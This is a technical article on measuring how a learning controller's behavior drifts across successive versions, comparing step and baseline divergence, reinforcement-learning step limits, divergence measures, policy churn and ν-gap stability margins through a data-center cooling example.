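# Measuring how a learning controller's behavior changes across successive versions

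## Versions, behavior and the choice of baseline

A learning controller is software that operates equipment using a rule fitted to data during training. Engineers refit the rule with newer data over the controller's working life. Such controllers steer cars, set the temperatures and fan speeds of cooling plants, and dose insulin from a pump. Engineers can usually read a conventional controller's rule from its code, but a learning controller's rule is stored in thousands or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the equipment will do in a given situation.

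A controller's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The operator collects logs from the plant, a training run fits a candidate policy to them, and engineers freeze the candidate, test it and release it. A policy frozen for release is a *version* (v0, v1, v2 and so on), and an *update* replaces one version with the next. The actions of v1 affect the readings v2 learns from. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop from action to changed environment to revised model. Some controllers keep learning in service and have no natural release dates, so engineers have to take snapshots and treat those as versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends keeping every updated model versioned and traceable, because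 learning in the field can improve performance and introduce behavioral drift at the same time.

Engineers compare two versions of a learning controller by their behavior, because differences in code and weights don't reliably show how much behavior has changed. Retraining can change behavior without changing any code. Renumbering the units inside a neural network moves almost every weight but doesn't change any actions. Near a decision threshold, however, a small change in one weight can turn "hold" into "shut down". If the versions have different architectures, they have no matching weights to compare. A fingerprint of the weight file shows whether the file changed, but not how much the behavior changed.

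Often the weights are unavailable anyway. A company that builds on an outside provider's language model sees only a model name and the model's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new release from the provider, an edited prompt template or a refreshed document store can each alter a product's behavior with no visible change in the product's own code. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two changes that look alike to the customer: the provider delivers the same model differently, or it puts a different model behind the same name. The paper cites researchers who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences on mathematics, sensitive questions and code, although nobody had disclosed when or how the models changed. Another study it cites found GPT-3.5 largely consistent between an early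 and a late version on 18 biases in managerial decisions, which suggests that whether a difference shows up depends a good deal on which behaviors are tested.

### Three instruments

A *frozen scenario suite* is a fixed set of test situations, with fixed simulators and scoring, on which engineers run every version. For a cooling plant, it might include a heat wave, a failed chiller and an ordinary night in March. The test is usually *closed-loop*, meaning that a version's actions change the simulated temperatures it faces next. Since the situations stay the same from v0 to v30, any change in the results comes from the controller or from chance. However, the suite covers only what its designers thought of, and it becomes outdated. A suite from the year of first approval has no scenario for equipment that arrived later.

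In *shadow mode*, a policy receives live inputs from the working plant and computes the action it would take. The surrounding software records that action but does not send it to the equipment, which another version controls. Engineers can run a new candidate this way before release. They can also keep v0 running in shadow mode for years and log where it would have acted differently from the controlling version. The comparison is *open-loop*, meaning that the shadow policy's actions do not affect its later inputs. If v0 would have cooled the hall more, its next inputs still come from the hall as the other version cooled it. The log therefore shows the disagreement at each moment but not the state the plant would have reached under v0.

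A *divergence metric* turns two records of behavior into a number, such as the difference between two mean temperature settings or a distance between probability distributions over actions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, uses the share of cases on which consecutive versions choose different outcomes, where the outcomes are coarse ones such as answer, abstain or escalate. This statistic does not detect changes within an outcome, such as when two versions both answer but give different answers. Averages can also miss changes in behavior. If a cooling controller runs two degrees warmer by day and two degrees colder by night, for equal hours, its mean setting stays the same.

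The measured divergence between two versions also depends on the *state distribution*, meaning how often each operating situation occurs when a given policy is in control. Two versions that disagree only in heat waves will show a small average divergence over a whole year but a large one over a hot July. Engineers who report a divergence therefore need to state which situations they averaged over and which version was in control when those situations arose.

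### Step divergence and baseline divergence

The instruments measure the difference between two policies, which someone has to choose. *Step divergence* is the measured difference between a version and the one before it. *Baseline divergence* is the difference between a version and a *reference policy*, a version that engineers keep unchanged, usually the first one approved. If D is the metric and v0 is the reference policy, the step divergence of version 30 is D(v29, v30) and its baseline divergence is D(v0, v30).

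Knowing all thirty step divergences does not fix the baseline divergence. For a metric that behaves like an ordinary distance, the steps set only a ceiling:

D(v0, v30) ≤ D(v0, v1) + D(v1, v2) + … + D(v29, v30)

The divergence between the first and last versions can vary widely below that ceiling, because each step divergence measures how far the controller moved but not in which direction. For example, thirty updates that each change the decision on 1% of cases could leave v30 different from v0 on 30% of cases, if every update affects new cases, or on none, if every second update undoes the one before. The ceiling holds for the share of changed decisions in *RADE* when engineers use the same cases throughout, but not for some common measures of distance between probabilities.

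In a constructed example that later sections reuse, a data center has a learning controller that chooses the temperature setpoint of its cooling air. The approval rule allows an update to change the mean setpoint by at most 0.2 °C from the previous version. Over some years the operator releases thirty updates, and all of them pass because each moves the mean by only 0.1 °C.

If every update moves the setpoint upward, v30 runs 3.0 °C warmer than v0. If each update is equally likely to move it up or down, independently of the others, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance from v0 is about 0.55 °C (root-mean-square, 0.1 times the square root of 30). The thirty review files would show the same sizes of change in both histories. The gap between the histories widens with more updates, because *directed accumulation* grows in proportion to the number of updates and *random accumulation*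 only with its square root. After 120 updates, the distances would be 12 °C and 1.1 °C. The rule would have allowed a total change of 6.0 °C over thirty updates, at the full 0.2 °C each, which is more than in either history.

Real series probably fall between these extremes, and even a slight bias in one direction matters. Suppose 60% of the updates go up and 40% go down. The average movement is then 0.02 °C per update, far too small for a reviewer to notice. After thirty updates, the bias contributes 0.6 °C, about as much as the random spread around it. After three hundred, it contributes 6.0 °C, against a random spread of about 1.7 °C. This bias has an obvious source in a cooling plant. Warmer air takes less electricity to produce, so a training objective that rewards low electricity use will favor upward steps whenever the data allow them.

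Measurement error makes the choice of baseline more important. The *noise floor* is the difference that engineers measure when they compare an unchanged version with itself. Suppose v0 runs for two separate weeks and its mean setpoint differs by 0.15 °C between them because the weather changed. Each of the thirty steps of 0.1 °C is then below the noise floor, but their total of 3.0 °C is twenty times the noise floor. An engineer who compares each version only with the one before it could truthfully report no detectable change all thirty times. Longer comparisons lower the noise floor, but cutting it to a third takes about nine times as many independent weeks. A simulator with fixed weather and fixed random numbers can bring it close to zero, though only for the simulated conditions.

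The reference policy must stay fixed for these measurements to work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed reference keeps the baseline from moving after each accepted update, and that replacing the reference can reintroduce cumulative drift unless someone compares the new reference with the old one. In the directed series of the cooling example, an operator who adopts v15 as the new reference would measure 1.5 °C at v30 and miss the other 1.5 °C.

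### The same pattern in accident research

Safety researchers described how organizations change in small steps well before anyone had to measure such change in software. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, compared everyday variations in how people do their jobs to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. Management pushes toward lower cost and workers look for ways to use less effort, so the variations become a systematic migration toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, defined "practical drift" as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He believed this drift explained how two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traced the maintenance of the MD-80 airliner up to the crash of Alaska Airlines flight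 261 in 2000, when a worn screw assembly in the tail failed. The manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, then to 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and, in 1996, about 2,550. Each extension made sense to the people who decided it, and once it had succeeded, it became the starting point for the next.

Dekker's figures show how far the total change from a baseline can exceed the change at any single step. After 1985 no single change lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60%, but the interval grew to roughly eight times the original. Checks of the wear itself also became less frequent, going from every 2,500 flight hours to about every 9,550 with the regulator's agreement. No rule required mechanics to record what they measured, so nobody could have plotted the wear against its starting value. Dekker also notes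 that the saving from a longer interval is visible at once, while the resulting loss of safety is hard to quantify. The same imbalance is easy to see in a cooling plant, where running warmer air lowers the next electricity bill but the lost safety margin becomes apparent only when a chiller fails.

It is less certain how far the idea explains accidents in general, because researchers picked these histories for ending in disaster, and the histories don't count the organizations that moved just as far and came to no harm. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) objects that explanations by drift treat the original rule as rational and optimal, so that any departure from it counts as a violation. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the migration that Rasmussen described, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how common it is. Rasmussen's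 gradient is the useful part for learning controllers, because it gives a reason to expect steps that lean one way. The objection about the original rule also applies to them, since v0 is a fixed point to measure from and may not have been the best controller.

### Changes around the controller, and changes that do harm

A plant can behave differently even when its controller has not changed, for example because servers are replaced, summers get hotter or a sensor ages. Machine-learning researchers call a shift in the inputs *data drift* and a shift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs *concept drift*. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* distinguishes both from instability that comes with a new model version. The distinction matters for measurement because plant logs mix the effects of drift with those of version changes.

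In the cooling example, suppose the mean setpoint was 22.0 °C in the first month under v0 and is 24.2 °C this month under v30, a rise of 2.2 °C. Between those months, the operator installed denser servers, which need colder air. Engineers replay this month's loads and weather in a simulator with v0 in control, and v0 settles at 21.2 °C. The change in the controller therefore raised the setpoint by 3.0 °C, and the new servers offset 0.8 °C of that rise. Engineers separate the two effects by running both versions on the same conditions to measure the change in the controller, and the same version on old and new conditions to measure the effect of the change in the surroundings. The effects separate this cleanly only if both versions respond to the new servers in the same way. Separating them also gets harder over a long series of versions, because the surroundings include whatever earlier versions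 did to the plant.

Neither quantity measures harm. Air that is 3.0 °C warmer may save electricity while keeping every server within its limits, or it may leave operators too little time to respond to a chiller failure. *RADE* uses a nonzero divergence to identify cases that need inspection, since an update may well improve decisions. For the same reason, approval tests usually look at performance, and many allow a new version to perform slightly worse, up to a limit known as the *non-inferiority margin*. However, a version may score as well as v0 while acting quite differently, or may fail despite acting almost exactly like v0 because the two differ in the one situation where it matters.

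Good results from the early updates in a series do not guarantee good results from later ones. In *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), researchers updated the weights of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B as they fed it a collection of 10,000 documents in increments. Performance improved at first, then got worse as the documents accumulated. The paper suggests that cumulative drift in the parameters caused the decline, but findings from a language model that answers questions may not apply to a cooling plant. Leaving a controller unchanged does not guarantee safety either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties any claim of safety to a particular system version, task and environment, so v0 can justifiably lose its approval when the servers around it change, even though its baseline divergence is exactly zero.

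## Step limits in reinforcement learning and the distance they leave unmeasured

In reinforcement learning, training software already computes the divergence between successive policies. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Two widely used algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), restrict how far each adjustment may move the policy. Both measure movement from the previous policy, so they restrict step divergence but not baseline divergence. These adjustments occur within a training run, and there may be thousands of them between two released versions, but steps add up in the same way at either scale.

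### The limit on a single update

Training software has to judge a new policy from data that the old policy collected. The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford used in 2002, gives the exact relation between the two policies' performance:

J(new) = J(old) + Σ ρ_new(s) · Ā(s), summed over all states s

J is the total reward expected from a policy, with later rewards discounted. The weight ρ_new(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. Ā(s) is the average *advantage* of the new policy's actions in state s, meaning the reward gained or lost if the new policy chooses one action there and the old policy chooses all the later ones.

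The software can estimate Ā(s) from the old data, but it doesn't know how often the new policy will visit each state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used the old policy's visits instead. They called the resulting estimate L(new) and proved a limit on how much it can overstate the true performance:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max KL(old ‖ new), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

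KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The maximum runs over all states. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that sets how much less each later reward counts, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. One of the two proofs shows where the penalty comes from. L correctly includes the effect of the first action on which the new policy departs from the old one, but leaves out how that departure changes the effects of later departures. Errors therefore arise only when there are two or more departures, which is rare if the policies are close.

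With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 subtracts 396 from the guaranteed reward. If the reward at each time step is between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. Schulman and colleagues noted that this penalty would force very small steps. TRPO instead requires the average KL divergence, over the states the old policy visited, to stay at or below a limit δ. They set δ to 0.01 in experiments with simulated robots, which learned to swim, hop and walk.

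"Trust Region Policy Optimization" limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies because a separate limit for every state was impractical. The paper could test a limit on the maximum only on a small pole-balancing problem, and concluded that the two limits had a similar effect. However, a limit on the average allows large changes in rare states. If a state makes up 0.1% of the old policy's visits, the KL divergence there can reach 10 without pushing the average above 0.01.

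PPO uses a simpler method, based on the ratio of each recorded action's new probability to its old one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how PPO changes the training objective to discourage ratios far from 1. In the common version, the objective stops rewarding movement beyond a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) points out that because all states share the same network weights, an update that keeps the ratios inside the band for the current batch can push them outside it for other states, including those in earlier batches.

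Language-model developers still use the same reasoning. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the TRPO bound, which guarantees improvement "at each update", and replaces the bound's maximum over all inputs with an average over the batch.

### From one update to fifty

If the software computed every advantage exactly and maximized the right-hand side of the bound at each update, expected reward would never fall, so the fiftieth policy would do at least as well as the first. Practical TRPO lacks this guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a weaker one, a δ-dependent limit on how much performance a single update can lose. Each of fifty updates can still lose performance within that limit. Both guarantees cover only what the reward measures. A reward for low electricity use can rise at every update while the plant's stability margin, its tolerance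 for error before temperatures start to swing, shrinks.

Neither guarantee limits the distance between the first and fiftieth policies. Suppose each version of the cooling controller draws its setpoint from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The KL divergence between two versions whose means differ by d degrees is d²/2, so a limit of 0.01 allows the mean to shift by up to 0.14 °C per update. Fifty such shifts in the same direction move the mean by 7.1 °C, and the KL divergence between the first and last policies is 25, which is 2,500 times the per-update limit.

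Policy changes compound across PPO updates. If an action starts with a probability of 1% and each update multiplies it by 1.2, it reaches 95% after 25 updates. Each new policy becomes the reference for the next update, so the software never compares the 95% with the original 1%.

### Distances that add up and distances that don't

The sum of the divergences between successive versions is an upper limit on the divergence between the first and last versions only if the measure obeys the *triangle inequality*. Under this inequality, the distance from v0 to v2 is never more than the distance from v0 to v1 plus the distance from v1 to v2.

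The *action disagreement rate* is the share of states in which two policies choose different actions. On a fixed set of states, it obeys the triangle inequality, because v2 can't differ from v0 in a state where both match v1. The rate works best when there are only a few distinct actions, such as starting or stopping a chiller. For a continuous setpoint, a shift of 0.1 °C in every state counts as 100% disagreement. If a policy chooses actions at random, two draws from it in the same state can also differ, which raises the noise floor.

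For one state, the *total variation* between two policies is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common, and it obeys the triangle inequality. If engineers coordinate the two policies' random draws so that their actions agree as often as possible, total variation is the probability that the actions still differ.

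*KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's, over actions drawn from the first policy. It measures how strongly, on average, such an action indicates that it came from the first policy rather than the second. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second policy never takes an action that the first sometimes takes. It usually changes when the two policies are swapped, and it does not obey the triangle inequality.

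*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinite values KL divergence can take by averaging the KL divergences from each policy to an equal mixture of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). Like KL divergence, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, although its square root does.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It is in the units of the action, here degrees, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

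The table shows the last four measures for the directed cooling series (thirty upward steps of 0.1 °C), again with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Measure | One step | Thirty steps added | v0 compared with v30 | Is the sum always a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.15 | 4.5 | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.00125 | 0.038 | 0.53 | No |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 0.035 | 1.06 | 0.73 | Yes |
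| Total variation | 0.040 | 1.20 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.1 °C | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C | Yes |

If thirty updates each have a logged KL divergence of 0.005 and all shift the controller's behavior in the same direction, the logged values add up to 0.15, but the true divergence between v0 and v30 is 4.5. This is because KL grows with the square of the shift, so thirty times the shift produces 900 times the divergence. If each step went up or down at random, the expected divergence between v0 and v30 would be exactly 0.15. Adding KL values is therefore right on average when the steps are random, but it underestimates the change when they share a direction, which is the more worrying case.

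The total variation sum of 1.20 is a valid upper bound, but it is uninformative here because total variation can never exceed 1. Total variation also becomes less sensitive as policies move apart. If the series continued to v60, the mean setpoint would move another 3.0 °C, but total variation would rise only from 0.87 to 0.997, while Wasserstein distance would double to 6.0 °C. Wasserstein distance is the easiest of the four measures to interpret for a setpoint, but it gives every degree the same weight, including the one that takes a server past its limit.

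Engineers who have logged only KL values can still calculate an upper bound on how much the policy has changed. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) extends this to averages over states. Each cooling step of 0.005 allows a total variation of up to 0.05, so the bound summed over updates reaches 1, the maximum, after twenty updates. At TRPO's limit of 0.01, it reaches 1 by the fifteenth update. Once the bound reaches 1, engineers can't rule out from the logs that the policy has changed completely. KL is also useful for predicting how many decisions an update to a language model will change.

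### The states used for the comparison

These measures each apply to one state at a time, and engineers average them over many states. The choice of states matters because the performance difference lemma weights each state by how often the new policy visits it. Engineers who average over logs from the old policy are calculating the stand-in L rather than the true performance J.

Suppose v30 makes a different chiller decision from v0 in 1% of ordinary hours and in every hour when the hall is very hot. The hall is very hot in 0.1% of hours under v0 and in 5% of hours under v30, which runs warmer. The two versions therefore disagree in about 1.1% of hours when v0 is running and about 6% when v30 is running.

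The error can even reverse the sign of the measured change in performance. Suppose each changed decision gains one unit of reward in an ordinary hour and loses two in a very hot hour. Then v30 appears to gain 0.008 units per hour when measured on v0's hours, but it loses 0.09 on its own.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) uses one fixed set of states to compare language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning. For each agent, it reports a baseline divergence, the KL divergence between the final policy and the policy from which training began. All the divergences were computed on the same 200 recorded traces from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents that had first learned to predict both the right actions and the computer's responses diverged least from their starting policies, and they also solved the most tasks when allowed sixteen attempts. Using the same states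 makes the agents' divergences directly comparable, but it can't reveal how the policies differ in states that only a final policy reaches.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much policies differ when the same algorithm trains them with different random seeds, and compared them on the states that the policies themselves visit. For each of 18 simulated control tasks, they trained ten policies per method and pooled the states that all ten had reached. They then computed the KL divergence in both directions for every pair of policies and averaged the results over the pool. They argued that the visited states are part of the learned behavior, because different gaits or ways of keeping balance lead a robot into different situations. On a fixed set of states, two policies might differ greatly in states that neither ever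 reaches.

Standard training produced large differences between policies that all earned high rewards. In one task, a simulated cheetah learned to start with a small hop in one training run, a walk in another and a medium hop in a third. The researchers then made each policy choose more randomly wherever its two internal estimates of future reward disagreed. This reduced the KL divergence between training runs by a factor of about 100, mostly without loss of reward. At the lowest divergences, reward fell by about 5% for one base algorithm and more than 10% for the other. More random policies have lower KL divergences almost automatically, so the researchers also measured the distance between the policies' actions over runs of 100 steps, which also fell.

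These policies were separate runs of one algorithm, so the study doesn't measure drift over a series of versions. It does suggest a second noise floor for operators who retrain from scratch. If the difference between v29 and v30 is no larger than the difference between two training runs on the same data, it may come from the random seed alone. The operator would need to train v30 at least twice to find out.

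Neither choice of states is enough for a long series. Adding up steps requires a fixed set of states, but a set recorded under v0 leaves out situations that later versions create. If engineers add those situations, they have to recalculate every earlier divergence, which they can do if they keep all the old versions runnable. They can then report one baseline divergence on the original states and another on states pooled from v0 and the current version.

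### Policy churn

Policies can change far more during training than their performance suggests. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, as they learned to play 15 Atari video games. Both agents estimate the value of each action and, apart from some random exploration, take the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each agent's network with a copy that was one update older and counted how often the preferred action differed in situations drawn from the agent's stored experience. Without the exploration, each policy always picks one action in a given situation, so this rate equals the average total variation between the two versions.

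A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. More than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN algorithm, gave a median estimate of 1,000 updates to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

Over ten million updates, a churn rate of 10% per update produces about a million changes of preferred action in the average state. A direct jump from the first policy to the last would change each state's preferred action at most once. The summed steps are still a valid upper bound on the total change, but the bound is about a million times too high, so it is uninformative. Churn causes the opposite error from the one in the directed cooling series, where the sum of KL values was far too low.

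The researchers ruled out several explanations. Churn persisted when they fixed the training data and when they replaced the moving learning targets with recorded returns. It dropped sharply when they let only a linear part of the network learn. They concluded that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a deep network in which every update can affect every state. Much of the churn does not lower the score, because many games offer several equally good actions or paths.

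At the late-training rate, a snapshot taken one update after the released version would rank a different action highest in about one state in twenty, with the same score. The experiments covered games and individual training updates, so the rate may be quite different for a cooling controller.

### Reducing churn

To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth added a training penalty on changes in the network's outputs for a second batch of states, drawn at each update separately from the batch used for learning. They argued that churn compounds because unintended changes in the value estimates distort the policy, which then distorts the next value estimates. The penalty reduced churn and usually improved performance across 20 tasks with live training and eight fixed datasets. With a PPO network four times the usual width, the average score on a simulated four-legged robot rose from about 3,014 to 4,917.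 On one of six maze tasks, penalizing policy churn lowered the average score, but the drop was within the spread between runs.

Schaul and colleagues had found that churn can also be useful. An agent whose preferences keep changing tries more actions, and in some games performance fell when they made the acting policy change less often. The two findings are compatible, because in the same experiments an acting policy refreshed only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so DQN's training produces far more churn than exploration needs. A controller running a working plant also has less use for accidental exploration.

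Other researchers reduced the number of updates. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a small navigation task in which PPO changed its policy using poor early value estimates and, around iteration 80, lost what it had learned. The alternative algorithm held its main policy fixed while a second policy explored, and did not change the main policy until round 30, once the value estimates had settled.

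*PACE* (2026) studied language-model agents that modify themselves. When an agent accepted every modification that appeared to raise its test score, it made between 13 and 21 changes per run on average, and an audit without random sampling found that 72% to 100% of them were not real improvements. Under rules that required statistical evidence, agents accepted fewer than one change per run. The needless changes lowered the smallest agent's accuracy on new tasks by about five percentage points but caused no net loss for the largest.

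Tang and Berseth's penalty compares the current network with the one just before it, so it has the same limitation as TRPO and PPO. It can shrink each step, but the steps can still add up in the same direction. A penalty on the distance from a fixed policy would limit the total change. Hussing and colleagues describe a standard form of reinforcement learning that subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. Their reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability, and they used it so that separate runs would stay close to it and therefore to each other.

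The operator of the cooling plant could use v0 as the reference instead. The last step in the directed series has a KL divergence of 0.005 when measured from v29, the same as the first step. Measured from v0, it raises the divergence by 0.295, from 4.205 to 4.5, so each further step in the same direction is penalized more than the one before. A large enough saving in electricity could still outweigh the penalty, and the penalty would also discourage changes that the plant needs, such as colder air for denser servers.

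## Cautious controller updates and the stability margin

In the 1990s, control engineers studied repeated updates to controllers simple enough to analyze with algebra. They linked the size of an update to a guarantee that the equipment would remain stable. The step limits in TRPO and PPO do not provide this guarantee. The engineers' guarantee also shows how quickly a series of small updates can use up a safety margin.

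### Stability and its margin

The cooling controller works in a closed loop, or feedback loop. It sends colder air when the hall gets too warm, but the servers take several minutes to cool. If the controller reacts too strongly, it keeps sending cold air after the hall has cooled enough, and then overcorrects in the other direction. The loop is *stable* if these swings die out and unstable if they grow.

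The *generalized stability margin* b(P,C) measures how far a plant P with controller C is from instability. It ranges from 0, for an unstable loop, to 1. According to *gapmetric*, a MathWorks reference page for the engineering software MATLAB, 1/b is the gain from disturbances at the plant to the controller's input and output. With a margin of 0.40, the loop therefore amplifies disturbances by at most 2.5 times, and the controller could react up to 133% more strongly before the loop became unstable.

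### The ν-gap between two controllers

Glenn Vinnicombe introduced the *ν-gap* (nu-gap) in 1993. It measures the distance between two linear systems, such as two plants or two controllers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output. For example, suppose a controller multiplies the temperature error by a fixed number, called its gain. If the gain rises from 1.00 to 1.04, the ν-gap between the old and new controllers is about 0.02.

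The ν-gap compares how systems behave inside a feedback loop, which can differ from how they behave alone. In a MathWorks example, two plants have a ν-gap of only 0.002, although one is stable on its own and the other is unstable. A simple controller stabilizes both and makes them behave almost identically. Two other plants are both stable and respond alike to slow changes, but one has an extra lag of about an eighth of a second, and their ν-gap is 0.61.

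If the plant stays the same and the controller changes from C0 to C1, the margin obeys this inequality:

arcsin b(P,C1) ≥ arcsin b(P,C0) − arcsin δ(C0,C1)

Here δ is the ν-gap, and arcsin converts each value to an angle. MathWorks gives a more general version that also subtracts arcsin δ(P0,P1) to account for a change in the plant. That term is zero here because the plant stays the same. Sasane (2011) cites a simpler result from Vinnicombe for plant changes, that the new margin is at least the old margin minus the ν-gap. The arcsin version guarantees a slightly larger margin.

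The inequality follows from distances on a sphere. At each frequency, the response of a controller with one input and one output is a complex number, which records how much the controller amplifies a swing at that frequency and how far it shifts the swing's timing. Each complex number corresponds to a point on a sphere of diameter 1. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) describes the ν-gap between two systems as the largest straight-line distance between their points at any one frequency.

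Another point on the sphere, the critical point, marks the response that would keep the plant swinging forever at that frequency. The loop's margin at that frequency is the straight-line distance from the controller's point to the critical point, and b is the smallest such distance over all frequencies. If an update moves the controller's point, its new distance to the critical point, measured along the sphere's surface, is at least the old distance minus the distance moved. This is the triangle inequality again, and a straight-line distance d corresponds to a surface distance of arcsin d.

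The definition of the ν-gap also includes a condition on how the two response curves wind around the origin, because distances alone do not show whether the new loop is stable. If a pair of systems fails this condition, the gap is 1.

### Twenty updates of 0.02

Suppose the first controller has a margin of 0.40 and each update moves the controller by a ν-gap of 0.02. In the worst case, the updates are *aligned*, meaning each one moves the controller straight toward the critical point. The guaranteed margin then shrinks as follows.

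| Updates | Guaranteed margin | Largest amplification of disturbances | Extra controller gain the loop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 times | 133% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 3.3 times | 88% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 4.8 times | 53% |
| 15 | 0.11 | 9.0 times | 25% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 87 times | 2% |

After the twenty-first update, the inequality no longer guarantees stability at all.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the actual margin may be much larger. In a worked example from MathWorks, a change in the plant lowers the guaranteed margin from 0.20 to 0.06, but the actual margin is 0.10. Much of the difference comes from the direction of the updates. Suppose the cooling controller starts with a gain of 1.00, and its plant would oscillate indefinitely at a gain of 2.55. Twenty upward updates raise the gain to about 2.47, just short of that point, while twenty downward updates of the same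 size lower it to about 0.41. The inequality guarantees a margin of 0.01 in both cases.

Engineers can often get a better guarantee by comparing the current controller directly with the first. If some of the twenty updates cancel each other out, so that the ν-gap between the first and last controllers is only 0.10, the guaranteed margin is 0.31 instead of 0.01. The direct comparison never gives a weaker guarantee than the chain of steps. With a good model of the plant, engineers can also calculate the current controller's margin on that model.

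The scale of the measurements also affects both b and δ. If the controller's output is in tenths of a degree, its gain goes from 10.0 to 10.4 instead of from 1.00 to 1.04, and the same update has a ν-gap of 0.004 instead of 0.02. The margin changes too, because the plant's response is now in different units. MathWorks advises engineers to choose weighting functions before they use the metric for design. Engineers tracking a series of updates would need to keep those weights fixed, along with the first controller.

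### Redesigning a controller from an imperfect model

Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, proposed using Vinnicombe's metric to limit controller adjustments. They were concerned that an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself as it learns about a plant, could become unstable or produce extremely large signals before it settled. Anderson, Bombois and colleagues (1998), in *Caution in Iterative Modeling and Control Design*, addressed repeated rounds of modeling and redesign. In each round, engineers fit a model to data from the running plant, design a better controller for that model, and install it. An operator who retrains a learning controller from plant logs follows much the same cycle.

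A model that is accurate under the old controller can be misleading under the new one. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, listed this among the reasons practitioners distrust adaptive control, because an adaptive algorithm can recommend a change that makes the real plant unstable. The new controller may excite fast swings that hardly appeared in the data, so the model doesn't capture how the plant responds to them.

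*A model reference approach to safe controller changes* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2006) gives a rule for sizing controller updates. Engineers decide what fraction of the margin they are willing to lose, say 30%, and estimate the model's error as a fraction of the margin, say 10%. The new controller may then move by at most the difference, 20% of the modeled margin. With a modeled margin of 0.40 at some frequency, the controller's point may move by 0.08, and the real plant keeps a margin of at least 0.28. The rule applies at every frequency, and the new controller must also stabilize the model. If the desired controller is too far away, engineers can use the method to design an intermediate one that moves the loop part of the way.

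This rule makes each change safe, but it does not set a minimum margin for a whole series. If the margin, recalculated with each new model, falls by the full 30% every time, it drops from 0.40 to about 0.01 after ten updates. The permitted step shrinks with the margin, so the rule never stops the series. Operators could instead set a fixed minimum, such as 0.30. If the plant does not change, the ν-gap between the first controller and the current one could then be at most about 0.107, which allows five aligned updates of 0.02 each.

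Updates of equal size can also have larger effects as the margin shrinks. Lecchini and colleagues cite Vinnicombe's result that, at each frequency, the change in the loop's response is at most the distance between the controllers divided by the product of the old and new margins. In the worst-case series above, an update of 0.02 can change the response by at most 0.13 at the first step and by as much as 55 at the twentieth.

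Anderson and Dehghani showed that the tests needed before a controller change require data from only a limited range of frequencies, whose width depends on the size of the change. But other tests may permit larger changes. Douma, Van den Hof and Bosgra, in *Controller Tuning Freedom under Plant Identification Uncertainty*, argued that another description of uncertainty, the double Youla form, outperforms the gap test.

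### Applying the margin to learned policies

A neural network is not linear, so engineers can't put it directly into the formula for b. Wafi (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that the margin can apply to a justified *linearization* around a steady operating point. This is a linear controller that reacts the same way as the network to small changes in its readings around that point. Engineers could then calculate the ν-gap between the linearized v0 and v30.

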